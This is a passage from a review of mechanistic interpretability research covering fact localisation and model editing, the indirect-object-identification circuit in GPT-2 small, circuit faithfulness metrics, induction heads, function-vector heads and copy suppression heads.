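Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, propose measuring how much of an effect the network itself produces. They use the effect of patching the whole activation as a reference, since this involves no training. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular directions add up to the effect of the whole activation. A direction can thus have a larger effect than the whole activation only if the remaining directions together have an opposing effect. In the example above, one diagonal moves the second coordinate by +1, the other moves it by −1, and the whole activation moves it by 0.

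They then trained directions at thousands of sites in language models. At 4,630 sites, patching the whole activation had no significant positive effect, even when they patched another region at the same time. A trained direction had a significant effect at 4,300 of these sites, though usually a small one. Much of the excess over whole-activation patching came from training objectives that reward larger effects, and it mostly disappeared when the objective was to match the effect of the whole activation. Tanyel and Ayvaz leave open whether to call such effects illusions or latent structure. They measured the effects of patching but not of weight edits.

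### Where the question stands

Later work has strengthened the evidence for the average pattern. *Mitigating Negative Interference in Multilingual Sequential Knowledge Editing through Null-Space Constraints* (2025) found strong effects at the subject's last token in six languages. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found both of Meng's sites in all four models it examined, with MLPs dominant at the early site and attention at the late one. Blocking the MLPs gave further evidence for the early site.

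Locating a single fact remains unreliable. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's city to layer 16, 12 or 20 depending on the wording of the prompt, and the Space Needle's to layer 18 or 14. These are only a few examples, and the layers are in roughly the same region of the model, but ROME requires choosing one layer to edit.

Researchers who edit models have kept the method but changed how they choose the layer. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) cites further evidence that the choice of layer predicts an edit's success better than tracing does, and proposes using gradients to choose it. According to *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026), edits to later MLP and attention components can outperform edits to early MLPs. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) still describes the first step of this mainstream approach as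 finding where knowledge is stored. But it defines the decisive layer as the one where an intervention best steers the model towards the new answer, which identifies where the answer can be controlled rather than where the fact is stored.

There is also direct evidence that edits leave the old fact in place. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) edited three models with ROME and a related method, MEMIT. For each model and method, they trained one mask that set between 4.5 and 15.3 per cent of the edited layer's weights to zero. On edits not used to train it, the mask made the model prefer the original answer again in 68 to 82 per cent of cases. The mask could not have learned those answers, so they must have survived the edit. When the team applied the mask during editing, the success rate of the edits fell from 98 to 38 per cent.

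Holmov and colleagues conclude that the edits suppress old facts by making later attention layers focus too heavily on the new signal. This would help explain why edited models often fail to update related facts, but it does not show where the original answers come from.

To answer that, researchers need cases where they already know the fact's location. *LACUNA* (2026) points out that comparing localisation methods with each other shows only whether they agree. Its testbed fixes which parameters will hold the information before the model sees the data, so researchers can compare a method's answer with the true location. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) takes a similar approach to causal interventions. It builds cases where the misleading interventions are known and scores detectors against them.

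## The circuit that picks the right name in GPT-2

Causal tracing shows roughly where information about a subject travels, but not how a model's parts work together to produce an answer. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tried to explain, from input to output, how GPT-2 small continues text such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the right answer is "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification, because Mary is the indirect object of "gave". It has become a standard test case for research on circuits, so other teams have examined their explanation unusually often.

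### The task and the proposed method

The team wrote 15 sentence templates and filled them at random from 100 English first names and a short list of places and objects. Each template came in two name orders, with the answer mentioned either first ("Mary and John … John") or second ("John and Mary … John"). On 100,000 such prompts, GPT-2 small scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3 per cent of the time. The right name's raw score was on average 3.56 higher than the wrong name's, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1.

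A person could solve the task in three steps: list the names, discard any that appears twice, and give the one that remains. Wang and colleagues concluded that GPT-2 small does much the same, using 26 of its 144 attention heads.

| Group | Heads | Part in the account |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first "John" and record its position |
| Previous token heads | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the next word |
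| Induction heads | 4 | Use that copy to detect the repeat by another route |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Carry the information about "John" to the end of the prompt, which turns later heads away from that name |
| Name mover heads | 3 | Attend to the remaining name and raise its score |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Raise the right name's score when the name movers are missing |

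The team found these groups by working backwards from the output. Their main tool was path patching, a form of activation patching that isolates one head's effect on one later component:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and on a copy with three unrelated names, and save every head's output from both runs.
2. Run the original prompt again with every head held at its original output, except the head under test, which gets its output from the copy.
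3. Record what the later component would now receive.
4. Insert only that value into a normal run on the original prompt, and measure the change in the lead.

Three heads stood out for raising the lead when the later component was the final output. On average, they gave 59 per cent of their attention to the right name. To check that these name movers copy names in general, the team calculated what each would output if it attended to only one name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

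The team then looked for heads that influence the name movers' queries and found the four S-inhibition heads ("S" is for the subject, John). These heads carry two kinds of information: the position of the first "John" and the name itself. By patching in outputs from altered prompts, the team could reverse one and leave the other intact. The results roughly followed a simple sum:

lead ≈ 2.31*P* + 0.99*T*

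*P* is 1 when the position information is correct and −1 when it points to Mary's position. *T* is 1 when the name information is correct, 0 when it concerns an unrelated name and −1 when it concerns Mary. With both reversed, the formula gives −3.30 and the team measured −3.16, so the model favoured "John" nearly as strongly as it had favoured "Mary". This is good evidence about the heads' role as well as their causal effect, because changing what they signalled changed the answer accordingly.

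When the team knocked out all three name movers, the lead unexpectedly fell by only 5 per cent, because backup heads made up for most of the loss. The team added the eight strongest backup heads to the circuit, using a cut-off they call arbitrary. Only four of the eight had behaved much like name movers before the knockout.

The team did not test some of the account. They left every MLP layer running throughout, and the model could not do the task without the MLP layers after the first one. They also skipped some checks on the duplicate token and induction heads for lack of time.

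### The original team's tests

To measure the circuit's faithfulness, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with an average. The gap between the right name's score and the wrong name's was then 87 per cent as large as in the full model.

A circuit can pass this test and still miss half the mechanism, because if a model runs two complete mechanisms side by side, either one is faithful alone. The team therefore tested completeness by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and checking whether the two still agreed. They agreed when the team removed random sets of heads or whole groups. But when the team searched for the worst case, it found sets whose removal left the two leads up to 3.09 apart, or 87 per cent of the original lead. A simpler circuit of 13 heads, with no backup or negative heads, was about as faithful as the circuit of 26.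 On the completeness test, it did worse when the team removed random sets or whole groups, and about as badly in the worst case.

The team also used the circuit to predict a failure. If the model finds the answer by discarding repeated names, repeating "Mary" should make it choose the wrong name more often. They added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" to the middle of each prompt, so that both names appeared twice. GPT-2 small then gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. When the extra sentence was about John instead, the figure was 0.4 per cent, so the added length was not the cause.

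This held-out test, which included a control, supports the claim that the model relies on detecting duplicates. It also shows that the account is incomplete. Discarding every repeated name leaves no answer here, so a model that strictly followed the three steps could only pick a name at random. GPT-2 small still preferred the right name 77 per cent of the time.

### A circuit that outperforms its model

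In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) started from that gap. They generated 200 prompts in the original format, 200 that mention the right name one extra time and 200 that mention it two extra times. They ran both the full model and the isolated 26-head circuit on each set.

| Prompts | Full model's lead | Circuit's lead | Faithfulness |
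|---|---|---|---|
| Original format | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.895 |
| Right name repeated once | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.285 |
| Right name repeated twice | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.586 |

A perfect match would score 1, so a score of 2.586 means the circuit does the task much better than the model it is supposed to explain, even though the three-step account implies that the circuit should have failed.

The knockout procedure caused the result. In the full model, the duplicate token heads operate at every position in the prompt. The circuit keeps their output only at the second "John", because no other name was repeated in the original prompts, and the knockout replaces their output elsewhere with averages. When "Mary" also appears twice, the full model detects both repeats, but the circuit keeps only the signal about John, and turning attention away from John always gives the right answer. The researchers know which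 name is the subject when they decide which positions to keep, so their knowledge of the answer leaks into the circuit.

Nainani and colleagues call this "S2 Hacking", after the label for the subject's second mention. It is visible in individual heads, such as S-inhibition head 8.6 (head 6 in layer 8, counting from zero). In the full model, this head divides its attention about equally between the second "John" and the second "Mary", but in the isolated circuit it gives "John" more than twice as much as "Mary". More prompts in the original format would not have exposed the problem, because they repeat only the subject's name and so have no second repeat to erase.

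The team then looked for the circuits that the full model uses on the new prompts by restoring connections that the knockout had cut and repeating the path patching. The new circuits contained the same 26 heads as the original. They also kept all 110 original connections and added 10 when the right name was repeated once and 20 when it was repeated twice, which gives overlaps of 92 and 85 per cent. These overlaps are high partly because the search began with the old circuit and only added to it. The stronger evidence is that path patching covered every head in the model and found no important new ones. The new circuits recovered about 77 per cent of the model's lead, so they are less complete than the original was on its own format.

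These results support the choice of heads but not the three-step description. Two other S-inhibition heads attend mostly to "John" even when "Mary" is repeated, which helps explain why the full model is usually right. "Discard the duplicates" also doesn't predict the effect of name order. With one extra mention of the right name, the model favored the right name by 2.83 when that name came first in the prompt and by 1.20 when the wrong name did.

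### What goes into a faithfulness score

A faithfulness score depends on the replacement values. Averages over the original prompts would have kept the signal that a name was repeated, so Wang and colleagues averaged over prompts with three different names instead. They also averaged separately for each template, which preserved grammatical information. The 87 per cent score therefore applies to the 26 heads combined with all the MLP layers and with averages that contain the sentence's grammar.

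The replacement values can also affect which circuit researchers find. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested a search algorithm that removes connections one at a time and restores those whose removal changes the output by more than a set threshold. At the same threshold on the name task, it kept an average of 353 connections when the replacement values came from an altered prompt and 2,195 when they were zero. The smaller circuits were slightly more accurate, at 91 per cent compared with 88.

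In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, Miller and colleagues (2024) set out the six ablation choices described earlier and warn that faithfulness scores are sensitive to such choices. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, also cite that paper for the point that an average can hide failures on individual prompts. Suppose the full model has a lead of 3 on each of two prompts, while the circuit has a lead of 6 on one and 0 on the other. The circuit's average lead matches the model's, but the circuit cannot choose between the names on the second prompt. According to Makou and colleagues, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) found that the name circuit fails systematically on some ordinary inputs.

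Researchers also have to decide how much of each chosen component to keep. Many studies select particular connections but then test a circuit that keeps every outgoing connection of the components involved. When Makou and colleagues compared the two approaches on a task in which models copy a repeated sequence, keeping the extra connections raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

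The choice of measure also matters. A circuit that ranks the right name above the wrong one on every prompt scores 100 per cent for accuracy, even if its probabilities are very different from the model's. Chen and colleagues ran one search method repeatedly with two goals, the second of which was stricter and left fewer ways to succeed. When the circuit only had to choose correctly between the two names, the least similar pair of circuits shared 6 per cent of their combined connections. When it had to match the model's probabilities for every possible token, the least similar pair shared 34 per cent.

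### The same heads with different signals

Wang and colleagues averaged their results over both name orders and all 15 templates. Such an average can describe one mechanism that the model uses on every prompt, or a mixture of several. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt to tell these cases apart. They used the same 15 templates in both name orders, with 100 prompts for each combination, or 3,000 in total.

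Franco and colleagues used a method for finding out why a head attends from one token to another. It splits the output of each earlier component into the directions that the head uses to match queries with keys, and treats each piece as a possible "signal". It then removes the most influential signals until the head's attention to that token falls below a threshold. Repeating the procedure on the components that produced the signals gives a circuit for the prompt. They compared pairs of circuits by the share of signals they had in common, and grouped similar ones together.

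In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two clear groups, one for each name order, and the wording made little difference. In Pythia-160M, they grouped mainly by wording. In Gemma-2 2B, neither name order nor wording separated them cleanly. Comparing only which components each circuit used made the groups less distinct, so much of the variation lies in what the components send to one another.

For example, the name mover head 9.9 appears in the typical circuit whether the answer is the first or second name, but very different signals guide its attention in the two cases. For "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four earlier heads mark "Kelly" with a signal that a language model labelled as the second item in a parallel pair. When the answer comes first, that signal can't pick it out, and the head relies on more general cues about sentence structure.

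The labels are less secure than the groups. In GPT-2 small, the labels for 63 per cent of the signals could distinguish the passages where the signal was strongest from random passages, and the team treats the interpretations as suggestive. Experiments by Nainani and colleagues, who used a different method, independently support the importance of name order. Both results make it unlikely that GPT-2 small uses a single procedure that depends only on which name is repeated.

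A difference between two circuits doesn't prove that the model computes the answer differently. Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for their copying task from five Pythia models, using common words for some and rarer words for others. The circuits had different connections, and the circuits for rarer words were larger, but connections found with one set of words also helped with the others. In every model except the smallest, the connections that most of the circuits shared were enough to achieve at least 99 per cent of a circuit's performance.

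The team trained small transformers to use two separate rules to check that their tests could detect a real difference, and the tests distinguished the two. They point out that Franco's team did not run the corresponding test, which is to try the circuit for one name order on prompts with the other. Without that test, we don't know whether the two groups in GPT-2 small are two mechanisms or two versions of one.

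### How many circuits fit

Researchers can list every possible circuit only in very small networks. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to report whether exactly one of two inputs was on. They found 85 circuits in it that did this perfectly. When they instead started from two candidate algorithms and searched the network for parts that behaved like each algorithm's steps, they found 159 perfect matches.

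Chen and colleagues looked for the same problem in GPT-2 on the name task. They trained a search for a subnetwork that works with everything else set to zero, then repeated it with a penalty for reusing connections. Two of the resulting subnetworks, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, chose the right name every time. They shared 96 connections, or 4.1 per cent of all the connections in either one. That is about twice the 46 or so that two random subnetworks of those sizes would share, though the team describes the overlap as close to chance.

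Over 20 searches with the penalty, only 11 connections appeared in every subnetwork. That is still far more than expected by chance, because each search kept about 3 per cent of the available connections, and a connection picked at random would almost never appear in all 20. The 11 connections scored over 90 per cent by themselves, and the team then intersected subnetworks in the same way to find three that scored 86.7 per cent.

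Those three connections show how an accurate circuit can be misleading. They run from the input to the first MLP layer, from that layer to the values of head 10.7, and from that head to the output. In the analysis by Wang and colleagues, head 10.7 is a negative name mover, which reduces the right name's lead in the intact model. In the stripped-down version, it produces the right answer. A likely explanation is that the head has lost the inputs that determine where it attends, so it spreads its attention evenly and lowers each name's score once per mention. "John" appears twice, so its score falls more. That would solve the task, but the intact head still has those inputs and attends selectively.

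The team also tested whether the three connections were essential. On prompts with mixed name orders, a search that could not use them never found a subnetwork with more than 80 per cent accuracy. The same search, run on each name order separately, did find accurate subnetworks, and the team concludes that no connection is indispensable. But within a single order, the answer is always the first name mentioned, or always the second, so a subnetwork could succeed by position alone, without detecting any duplicate.

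Many subnetworks can therefore perform the task, which weakens any claim to have found the only circuit. But the intact model may not use all of them, or use them equally. The search optimises for subnetworks that give the right answer, and some may do so in ways the full model does not.

### Circuits that change with the sample

The same method may not find the same circuit twice. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) measured how much circuits vary, using a family of fast, gradient-based search methods on three tasks, including the name task, in GPT-2 small and two Llama models. The researchers redrew the prompts 100 times from the same collection, with repeats allowed, and ran the search on each draw. On average, two of the resulting circuits shared 56 per cent of their combined connections. When the researchers paraphrased the prompts instead, the figure was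 80 per cent. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the overlap is at least 80 per cent when the prompts are redrawn.

Part of the variation comes from the model. When the researchers measured the effect of individual connections in GPT-2 small exactly, the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. Averaging over 100 prompts would reduce the standard error to about 5 per cent of the mean (0.5/√100), which is enough to identify a strong connection but may not be enough to tell whether a middling one is above or below a cut-off. The fast approximations were noisier, with a standard deviation that often exceeded the mean.

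Some of the unstable circuits also matched the full model poorly. Those from the resampled prompts gave a different answer from the model on 44 per cent of inputs on average. In one of the Llama models, changing the search settings on the name task produced circuits that overlapped as little as 7 per cent with a typical one, but all of them gave a different answer from the model on at least 69 per cent of inputs. These figures are mainly evidence against automated searches, and weaker evidence against heads that Wang and colleagues identified by hand and tested with several kinds of intervention.

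### Whether the circuit belongs to the task

A circuit might matter to a task only because the model needs it for everything. Li and Subramani (2026) tested this in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, using six tasks, including the name task, arithmetic and science questions, and five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. They ran 1,000 examples per task and defined a task's circuit as the components that ranked in the top tenth by estimated importance on at least half of the examples.

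With the main search method, these circuits were consistent. For the median combination of task and model, the task's circuit contained 88.6 per cent of the components listed for an individual example. For most tasks, removing the circuit also hurt performance more than removing a random set with the same number and type of components. But removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more, on average, than removing another task's circuit. With a second search method, the difference was 5.4 points.

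The two search methods also found different circuits for the same task, with an overlap of 0.23. The main method's circuits for two different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56. A low overlap could therefore come from a change of method rather than a change of task.

Li and Subramani also built circuits from single neurons in the MLP layers. Removing a task's own neurons lowered its accuracy by 29.4 points more than removing another task's, but only 3.9 per cent of a typical example's neurons came from the task's circuit. Removing the name task's neurons, however, did not affect accuracy at all. That would make sense if attention heads do most of the computation specific to this task, as in the original account.

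These results don't transfer directly to the 26 heads, because the circuits that Li and Subramani found consist largely of whole MLP layers, which the original team left out. In one Llama model, 14 of the 17 components common to all six tasks were MLP layers. The evidence from GPT-2 medium is closer. Li and Subramani, like Makou and colleagues, report that Merullo and colleagues (2024) found that the name task shares about 78 per cent of its heads with a task about the colours of objects. This reuse is compatible with the original roles, since a head that copies names could well copy colour words too. But it counts against treating the circuit as a module for one task that an engineer could remove without affecting others.

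### What held up and what narrowed

The best-supported claim is that these heads cause GPT-2 to pick the right name. Path patching on new kinds of prompt found the same heads, and Franco and colleagues found mostly the same ones without patching. Most of the roles assigned to the heads have held up too, especially those of the name movers and S-inhibition heads, which the original team tested by changing what the heads copied or signalled. The evidence is weaker for the backup heads, only half of which behaved like name movers to begin with, and later work has reinterpreted the negative heads.

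The finding is narrower than the phrase "the circuit for indirect object identification" suggests. The isolated circuit matches GPT-2 small on the original format but not when the other name is repeated, and the rule about discarding duplicates is at best an approximation. Results from other models are mixed. Tigges and colleagues (2024), as summarised by Makou and colleagues, found that the algorithm stayed stable across Pythia models of different sizes and through training, while the components that carried it out changed. In a first look at GPT-2 medium, the original team found that some of the heads acting directly on the output did not attend to the names.

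The idea that the circuit is unique has held up worst, and the original paper already gave reason to doubt it. Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit failed the hardest completeness test and that a circuit half the size was about as faithful. Readers who remembered only the diagram and the 87 per cent figure had less reason to expect the later results than those who knew about the failed test.

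## Two attention-head stories tested on ordinary text

The original description of the name circuit came from 15 sentence templates, and it became less accurate when researchers changed the format. Researchers have tested two other accounts of attention heads on ordinary web text, where they don't control which patterns appear. One is that induction heads continue sequences that occurred earlier in a text. The other is that copy suppression heads stop a model from repeating earlier words too readily.

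### How two heads continue a pattern

Suppose a text has already mentioned "Dursley", which a model splits into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley". When "urs" appears again, "ley" is a good guess for the next token. The circuit for repeated sequences produces this prediction with two heads. At the first "ley", a previous-token head in an early layer records that the preceding token was "urs". At the second "urs", an induction head in a later layer forms a query that matches that record, so it attends to the first "ley" and raises the score of "ley" as the next token.

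One head can't normally do this alone. Its match score for two positions depends on what those positions contain, and without an earlier head, the position of "ley" contains nothing about "urs".

Researchers at Anthropic found this circuit in 2021 in models with two layers of attention and no MLPs, which are simple enough to analyse from their parameters. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, defined the behaviour in a way that also works for larger models. They show a model a repeated sequence of random tokens. To count as an induction head, a head must attend to the token that followed the current one the first time and raise that token's score. Because the tokens are random, the head can't rely on which words usually go together.

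Heads that meet this definition can use different mechanisms. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of a second one, in which an earlier head records the position of the previous "urs" and the induction head attends to the position after it.

### The case for a larger claim

The 2022 paper argued that induction heads might be responsible for most "in-context learning" in large models, perhaps by matching similar tokens as well as identical ones. It measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts text after reading more of it:

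in-context learning score = loss at token 500 − loss at token 50

Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over many texts. A more negative score therefore means more in-context learning. The team analysed 34 models, the largest with 13 billion parameters, and carried out more than 50,000 ablations of attention heads. They offered six arguments:

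- In models with more than one layer, in-context learning jumped from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 units early in training, and induction heads formed in the same window. A gain of 0.4 makes the right token about 1.5 times as probable.
- The team changed the architecture so that each key could include information from the previous token, which makes induction possible in a single layer. One-layer models then showed the jump too, and two-layer models showed it earlier.
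- In small models without MLPs, ablating the induction heads removed almost all in-context learning.
- In the 13-billion-parameter model, some heads that met the definition also did more abstract matching. One helped translate between English, French and German.
- In small attention-only models, the team could work out from the parameters that these heads should copy repeated sequences.
- The measurements looked similar in small and large models, so the same mechanism might operate in both.

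The team also graded its own evidence, separating a modest claim from an ambitious one:

| Claim about induction heads | Small models without MLPs | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

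The grades are lower for large models because the team did not run ablations on them. It also had only about 15 snapshots of each large model during training, so two changes could look simultaneous when they weren't. Olsson and colleagues suggested a plausible alternative, that models might learn to combine heads across layers at this point in training, which would produce induction heads and other useful circuits together. The altered one-layer models are evidence against this explanation in the simplest case, because they have no second layer, but they don't rule it out for large models.

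Other researchers nevertheless adopted the ambitious claim. The survey *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) describes induction heads as "assumed critical" for in-context learning because the two appear together.

### Testing the two-head mechanism

In 2022 Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, introduced a way to test whether an account of a circuit leaves out anything important. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* starts from the idea that a mechanistic story implies which activations could change without affecting the model's behaviour. In the induction experiment, the test works as follows:

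1. State which parts of the calculation matter and what information each part uses.
2. Pair each test text with another text chosen at random.
3. Run the model on the test text, but use activations from the other text wherever the story implies that the difference shouldn't matter.
4. Measure how much worse the model's predictions become. If the story is complete, they should stay about as good as before.

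This is a form of resampling ablation in which the story determines what to replace. A more specific story allows more replacements, which makes the test harder to pass.

The post *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* applies the method to a two-layer model without MLPs, with eight heads in each layer. The researchers identified two induction heads by looking at attention patterns. They then tested the model on web text, scoring its predictions only after tokens for which repeating earlier text is generally useful. Replacing the two heads' outputs with outputs from other texts raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213. They scored each story by how much of this increase it avoided:

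loss recovered = (0.213 − loss under the story) / (0.213 − 0.160)

The simple account makes three claims about an induction head's inputs. The value comes only from the token being copied, the key comes only from the previous-token head, and the query comes only from the current token. Tested separately, these claims recovered 90, 79 and 51 per cent of the loss. Together they recovered 35 per cent, so the account left out much of what affects the heads' behaviour.

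The researchers then revised the account several times:

| Account | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| Simple two-head account | 35% |
| Other first-layer heads also contribute, in a way that doesn't depend on where they attend in a particular text | 62% |
| Queries and keys also use information from the last three tokens | 76% |
| The previous-token head and several others run unaltered | 91% |
| Some of those heads act as if they attended only to the current token | 86% |
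| The previous-token head also behaves differently around certain punctuation and short words | 89% |

The account that recovered 91 per cent scored highest, but it makes fewer claims. An account that left the whole model unaltered would recover 100 per cent and explain nothing. The researchers therefore went back to a more specific account with a lower score.

Using three tokens makes sense in the Dursley example. The second "urs" follows a second "D", so matching both tokens gives better evidence of a repeat than matching "urs" alone. A corrected diagram of the model from the 2021 study also supports this. It shows two induction heads drawing on an earlier head that attends to the last several tokens.

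The researchers chose each revision after seeing how the previous one performed, so 89 per cent measures how well they could fit this model and doesn't predict results for others. They also recovered less of the loss when they scored predictions after every token. Still, the first account's low score shows that the two-head mechanism is only part of what these heads do, even in a two-layer model. Some of the original authors seem to have expected this. When the Redwood researchers asked them to guess the result of the first test, they were roughly right.

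### Which heads drive few-shot learning

Researchers also use "in-context learning" to mean few-shot learning, in which a prompt gives several worked examples of a task and the model has to complete a new one. For example, a prompt might list words with their opposites and end with a word whose opposite the model must supply. Olsson and colleagues distinguished this meaning from their own and chose to measure loss because it was more general.

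Their results already gave some evidence that the two abilities differ. After the early jump, the in-context learning score was about the same in a two-layer model as in one with 13 billion parameters. Larger models are generally much better at few-shot tasks, so the score can't be a good measure of few-shot ability.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with another candidate, function-vector heads. Todd and colleagues and Hendel and colleagues had found that a model carries a compact representation of a task, called a function vector, which can make it perform the task without useful examples. Yin and Steinhardt identified the heads that supply this vector in three steps:

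1. Average a head's output over normal prompts for one task.
2. Shuffle the answers in the examples so that they no longer show what the task is.
3. Replace the head's output on the shuffled prompts with the average, and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.

They did this for 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, and took the top 2 per cent of heads on each measure. In seven models the two groups did not overlap, and in the other five the overlap was 5 to 15 per cent. But the scores were related. In most models, function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and induction heads ranked about as high on the function-vector score.

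This relationship affects ablation results. When Yin and Steinhardt removed the heads with the highest induction scores, few-shot accuracy fell more than when they removed random heads. They then repeated the test but kept any head whose function-vector score was in the top 2 per cent. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads then reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still caused a large drop, even when they kept the strongest induction heads. The main pattern also held when they replaced a head's output with zero or with another head's output.

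On the loss-based score, the order reversed. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads had a larger effect than removing function-vector heads, although the gap narrowed as models grew. The choice of measure therefore explains much of the apparent conflict with the 2022 paper.

The comparison probably favors function-vector heads slightly, because Yin and Steinhardt selected them for their causal effect on few-shot tasks, but selected induction heads for their attention patterns on random tokens. This holds even though the researchers used different tasks for selection and testing. The small effect of removing the other induction heads is more informative, but it may understate their importance if other heads compensate, as the backup heads did in the name circuit.

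Induction heads may still matter to how few-shot learning develops. In the Pythia models, few-shot accuracy started to rise at about the same time as induction heads appeared, after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps. Function-vector heads appeared around step 16,000. Many of them had behaved like induction heads earlier in training, while Yin and Steinhardt found no heads that changed in the other direction. The two researchers suggest that the simpler mechanism may help models learn the more complex one, but they did not test this by removing induction heads during training. Olsson and colleagues had warned that their evidence was stronger for when induction heads form than for the end of training.

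Induction heads are still necessary for some tasks in larger models. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), models had to learn to predict synthetic token sequences from the prompt. Zero-ablating the induction heads reduced performance to chance in models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and severely harmed it in a model with 3 billion. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect. The task depends on patterns in token sequences, so it is close to the behaviour that defines induction heads.

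There is therefore good evidence that induction heads exist in many models and help them continue repeated patterns. But they don't explain most of large models' in-context learning on few-shot tasks, at least in the models Yin and Steinhardt tested. Whether they explain most of it when in-context learning is measured by loss remains unproven.

### Whether the heads recur

Most of the evidence above comes from single training runs. Olsson and colleagues trained each of their models once, and models trained on the same dataset saw the same examples in the same order. A second run from different random initial parameters might have produced a different circuit.

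Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, tested this for the first half of the induction mechanism, the previous-token head. He used Pythia models with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters and nine random seeds for each size, or 36 models in all. At 16 points in training, he ran them on ten stories of about 1,000 words and measured how much attention each head gave to the preceding token:

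score = average over positions *i* of the attention from token *i* to token *i* − 1

In all four model sizes, high-scoring heads emerged at around 1,000 training steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens. This is close to the 2.5 to 5 billion tokens that the 2022 paper reported for induction heads in Anthropic's models. The average correlation between training curves was 0.99 for seeds of the same size and 0.95 for models of different sizes. Larger models developed the heads slightly earlier, and their strongest heads gave more attention to the previous token.

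The location of the heads was less consistent. In the smallest model, the strongest head was usually in layer 3 or 4, depending on the seed, and positions varied more across model sizes. The numbering of heads within a layer is also arbitrary. A claim such as "models of this kind develop a previous-token head early in training" can therefore generalise even though a claim about a particular numbered head doesn't.

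Trott measured only where the heads attend. A head can attend to the previous token without passing on anything useful, so his results don't show that each model uses these heads for induction. He also acknowledges that this is an easy test of generality, because all his models belong to one family and were trained on the same data.

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) offers a possible reason why induction heads form so reliably. It proves that, for a simplified transformer and a minimal task, training stays in a 19-dimensional subspace of the parameter space. In the paper's experiments, only 3 of those dimensions accounted for the emergence of an induction head, and the time it took to emerge grew with the square of the context length. Real language models can change in many more ways during training, so the proof doesn't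 carry over to them directly.

### From negative name movers to copy suppression

The second case began with the name circuit's two negative name mover heads, which lower the score of the correct name. It was unclear from the name task alone why a trained model would have such heads.

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied one of them, head 10.7 in GPT-2 small, on OpenWebText, a public imitation of the model's training data. They concluded that its main job is to stop the model from copying words too confidently. In the phrase "All's fair in love and", for example:

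1. Earlier layers predict that "love" will come next, because it has already appeared.
2. Head 10.7 detects this prediction and attends to the earlier "love".
3. It lowers the score of "love", which makes other words, such as "war", more likely.

This also explains the odd behaviour on the name task. The name movers copy "Mary" from earlier in the sentence, so head 10.7 suppresses it as it would any other copied word, even though "Mary" is the correct answer. The suppression is too weak to change the model's answer. On general text, the head reduces the model's overall loss.

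The team first sampled from the 5 per cent of predictions that head 10.7 affected most, which accounted for half of the head's benefit to the model. It counted a prediction as copy suppression only if the repeated word was among the model's ten most likely predictions before the head acted, among the two tokens the head attended to most, and among the ten tokens whose scores the head lowered most. About 80 per cent of the sampled predictions met all three conditions.

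This sample still consists of the strongest examples, the kind of evidence that misled researchers about BERT's neurons. But the team also tested the account against the head's parameters, which don't depend on a choice of texts. It calculated what the head would do for each token in the model's vocabulary of about 50,000:

- If the head attends to a token, that same token is among the ten it suppresses most in 84.7 per cent of cases.
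- If the model is predicting a token, the head matches that prediction more strongly with the same token than with any other in 95.7 per cent of cases.

The second result might only show that the head matches similar vectors, because GPT-2 small uses the same vectors to represent input tokens and to score predictions. To test this, the team repeated the calculation with the current token in place of the predicted one. The match was much weaker, which supports the claim that the head responds to predictions.

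Calculations from parameters also simplify by treating each position as if it held information about one token. On real text, in 78 per cent of the cases where head 10.7 attended strongly to a token, that token was among the ten it suppressed most. This is fairly close to the 84.7 per cent calculated from the parameters.

### How much of the head the account explains

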